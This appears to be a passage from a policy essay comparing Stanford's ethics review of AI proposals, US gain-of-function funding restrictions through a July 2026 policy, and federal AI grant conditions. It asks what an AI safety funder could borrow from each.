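The institute judges scientific merit first and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members, usually professors, read each proposal, including one who knows the field and one from another discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals immediately and sends others back with objections that the applicants have to answer. This takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics &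 Society Review*. The panel then makes a recommendation, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

The panel accepted some weak safeguards. One team was developing a sensor to measure stress at work, which an employer or a repressive government could use to spy on people. When the panel asked for specific protections, the team explained how it would protect its data but not what should happen once somebody sold the technology. The team eventually promised to describe the privacy features and why they mattered in every paper. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't bind a company that copied the sensor without those features.

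Another team was building models to interpret remote sensing data, such as satellite images. The team argued that authoritarian states could already gather the data for mass surveillance, so its own work would add little. The panel objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without asking for a reply.

### What the researchers reported

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37 per cent of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if they had to. Some 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 37 to 77 per cent.

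Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, two of which were large. One engineering team rebuilt its main research question around privacy. Some of the benefit came before the panel read anything. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the reviewers.

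None of this shows that the review prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' earlier views on ethics and no comparison group. A few participants had chosen the grant programme because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most. Many projects were also so early that there was little to observe.

The later record is larger but has the same limits. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61 per cent of projects and bias in 80 per cent. The most encouraging case involved a team planning software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples on the review's form made the team realise that someone could use the software to invent poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than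 the team first offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help.

A funder could test whether the review prevents harm by exempting some approved projects at random and comparing them with the reviewed projects a few years later. If 20 per cent of unreviewed projects released something the funder regretted, and review cut this to 10 per cent, the funder would need about 200 projects in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Stanford had not reviewed that many projects in total by late 2024.

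The evidence on AI conferences has a similar gap. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such reviews mostly covered a single round and did not examine whether the process shaped later research. By the time a conference reviews a paper, the researchers have finished the work and often posted it online.

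### Dangerous biology, from a pause to a ban

The US government has tried much harsher conditions in biology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the most controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. These experiments may help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

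A 2024 policy combined oversight of "dual-use research of concern", meaning work that somebody could readily turn to harm, with oversight of pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect as scheduled on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

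The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requires these terms in every federal life-science grant and contract:

- The recipient certifies that it does not carry out or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or other risky life-science research abroad, in breach of the order.
- The recipient agrees that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
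- The government may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the researcher's employer.
- A violator may lose its current federal funding immediately, and its eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The word "material" comes from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get paid, if the statement mattered to the payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a laboratory technician has a financial reason to report a false certificate. The clause should make such cases easier to win, but a court may still ask whether officials really treated the issue as important.

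The term on employers gives a university with hundreds of laboratories a strong reason to check them all, because one careless scientist could cause the others to lose their grants. The government therefore gets a lot of monitoring without hiring inspectors.

### The policy of July 2026

Officials missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced it eight days later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

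The policy bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A project that might produce any of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a new national panel, which should normally give it within 90 days.

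Applicants must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and their institution must certify that the application is truthful. The national panel may randomly audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise such a result can also lose funding, which will make some scientists more careful and lead others to avoid the area.

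The policy also covers work that the government doesn't pay for. An institution with federal life-science money must report its privately funded research each year if that research might be dangerous. Laboratories without federal money are only strongly encouraged to comply and warned about their future eligibility. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop privately funded research altogether. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on such research within 180 days, but over a year later the policy left the matter to a working group.

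Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when a scientist uses software to design a new pathogen. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the pathogen, or earlier if the work involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

### What the conditions have cost so far

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is running. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government had also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. A drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis would still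 be dangerous, so some of these suspensions may be justified. But the suspensions go well beyond the three types of virus that the 2014 pause covered, and a year's delay can break up a small research team.

Scientists disagree about the policy, and its critics include Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of dangerous experiments. He thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Others warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

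These are informed predictions, but nobody seems to have counted the researchers who abandoned a project or changed fields. There also seems to be no public figure for violations or five-year bans. So far, the suspended projects show that officials can stop work quickly, but not that they stop the right work. The new panel has to report on its recommendations every year, so better evidence may come.

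### Nine sets of AI conditions in 40,514 notices

Other federal agencies have hardly used grant conditions to control AI. In 2023, public housing officials were found to have used security cameras bought with federal crime-prevention grants to watch their own tenants, in some cases with facial recognition. Members of Congress asked the housing department to intervene. The department replied that nobody had broken a rule, then banned automated surveillance in future grants.

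Bateyko and Levy (2025) tell this story in *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of how often agencies think of such conditions in advance. (A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, the document that invites applications and sets out the terms.) They collected 40,514 notices that agencies outside defence and intelligence had posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's central grants website. They searched these for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 notices that matched, and kept the 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it.

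Only nine of the 407, or about 2 per cent, set explicit conditions on AI. Some required disclosure. In 2018, for example, the National Institute of Justice asked for prototypes of AI tools for combating human trafficking so that a third party could audit them. Others discouraged or prohibited the use of AI. The Library of Congress banned generative AI for making educational materials, and the State Department excluded AI projects from one programme partly because it had nobody qualified to evaluate them. None of the conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe was meant to keep AI from becoming more capable.

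The count is incomplete. Agencies don't have to post the full text of a notice on Grants.gov, and the data leave out the National Science Foundation and NIH, which fund much of the country's basic research. The study therefore could not have included the foundation's 2023 call on safe learning-enabled systems, which excluded ordinary performance improvements. The true share of notices with AI conditions may well be higher than 2 per cent, but it would have to be many times higher for such conditions to be common.

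Bateyko and Levy also note that agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. Agencies can recover money from grantees who stray from a grant's goals, but they seldom do, and their oversight focuses more on fraud than on results.

### What a private funder could copy

Stanford's review would be the easiest of these schemes for an AI safety funder to adopt, because it needs no legal powers. The funder would review only proposals it already wanted to support, and would pay once the applicants had agreed to specific safeguards. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff or junior researchers could clear about half the proposals without involving professors. The review would add a week or two, which would matter most to a funder that tries to move as fast as Coefficient Giving now does.

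Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns into 14 categories, none of which was the risk of speeding up AI, so the form would need a question about it. If a charitable funder had paid for FrontierMath and asked how an AI company might use it, a reviewer could have asked who would own the problems and what the contributing mathematicians would be told. Epoch had to deal with both questions after the complaints.

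Under the biology policy, a project has "the potential" for a banned outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are possible but very unlikely. A safety funder could borrow the test by asking people who train large models whether there is a non-trivial chance that an AI company would adopt the project's results. This test wouldn't settle what counts as capabilities work, but reviewers would all be answering the same question.

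The 24-hour rule might be worth copying too. Grantees would agree that if they came across a way to make models much better, they would stop, tell the funder and wait before sharing it. This is one of the few conditions that could take effect before publication. The funder would have to rely on the grantee's honesty, and would need to reply quickly so that harmless results weren't held back for months.

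### Why the same threat is weaker from a private funder

Biologists could long simply check whether a pathogen was on a list, but nobody can draw up an equivalent list of dangerous AI ideas. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the 2026 policy replaces frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with a test based on potential consequences. Separate federal rules still list the most hazardous organisms and toxins, but the new test requires a judgement much like the one that AI funders face, and critics complained almost immediately that it was vague.

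The larger difference is how much the recipient has to lose. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science money could lose $1 billion from a five-year funding ban if it hid a prohibited experiment. Even if the chance of detection and full punishment is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 million, far more than most single experiments are worth.

If a foundation gives an AI nonprofit $1 million a year, refusing to fund it for five years would cost the nonprofit $5 million. If an AI company offers the nonprofit $1 million for work that the grant forbids, the foundation needs more than a 20 per cent chance of catching the breach for the threat to outweigh the offer. If the company would also replace the lost grants, the threat won't deter the nonprofit, even if the foundation is certain to catch the breach.

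The billion-dollar penalty is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because officials may hesitate to punish an entire university for what one laboratory did. A private funder's threat not to renew a grant is smaller but more believable, because it is much easier to carry out. Coefficient Giving is the private funder whose power over grantees is closest to the government's. Some organisations would probably close if it excluded them for five years, and it could require those grantees to disclose risky work that other donors paid for. However, it can't use the False Claims Act, so it would have to sue over a false certificate like any other party to a contract.

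Even Coefficient Giving has little power over individual researchers, because AI companies pay very well for the work that a safety funder would forbid. Few drug companies, by contrast, would want to pay virologists for experiments that the government has banned. Bernstein and colleagues argued that Stanford's review did not threaten academic freedom, because researchers could still seek money elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the review, but it also means that an AI researcher who dislikes a funder's conditions can take a job at a company.
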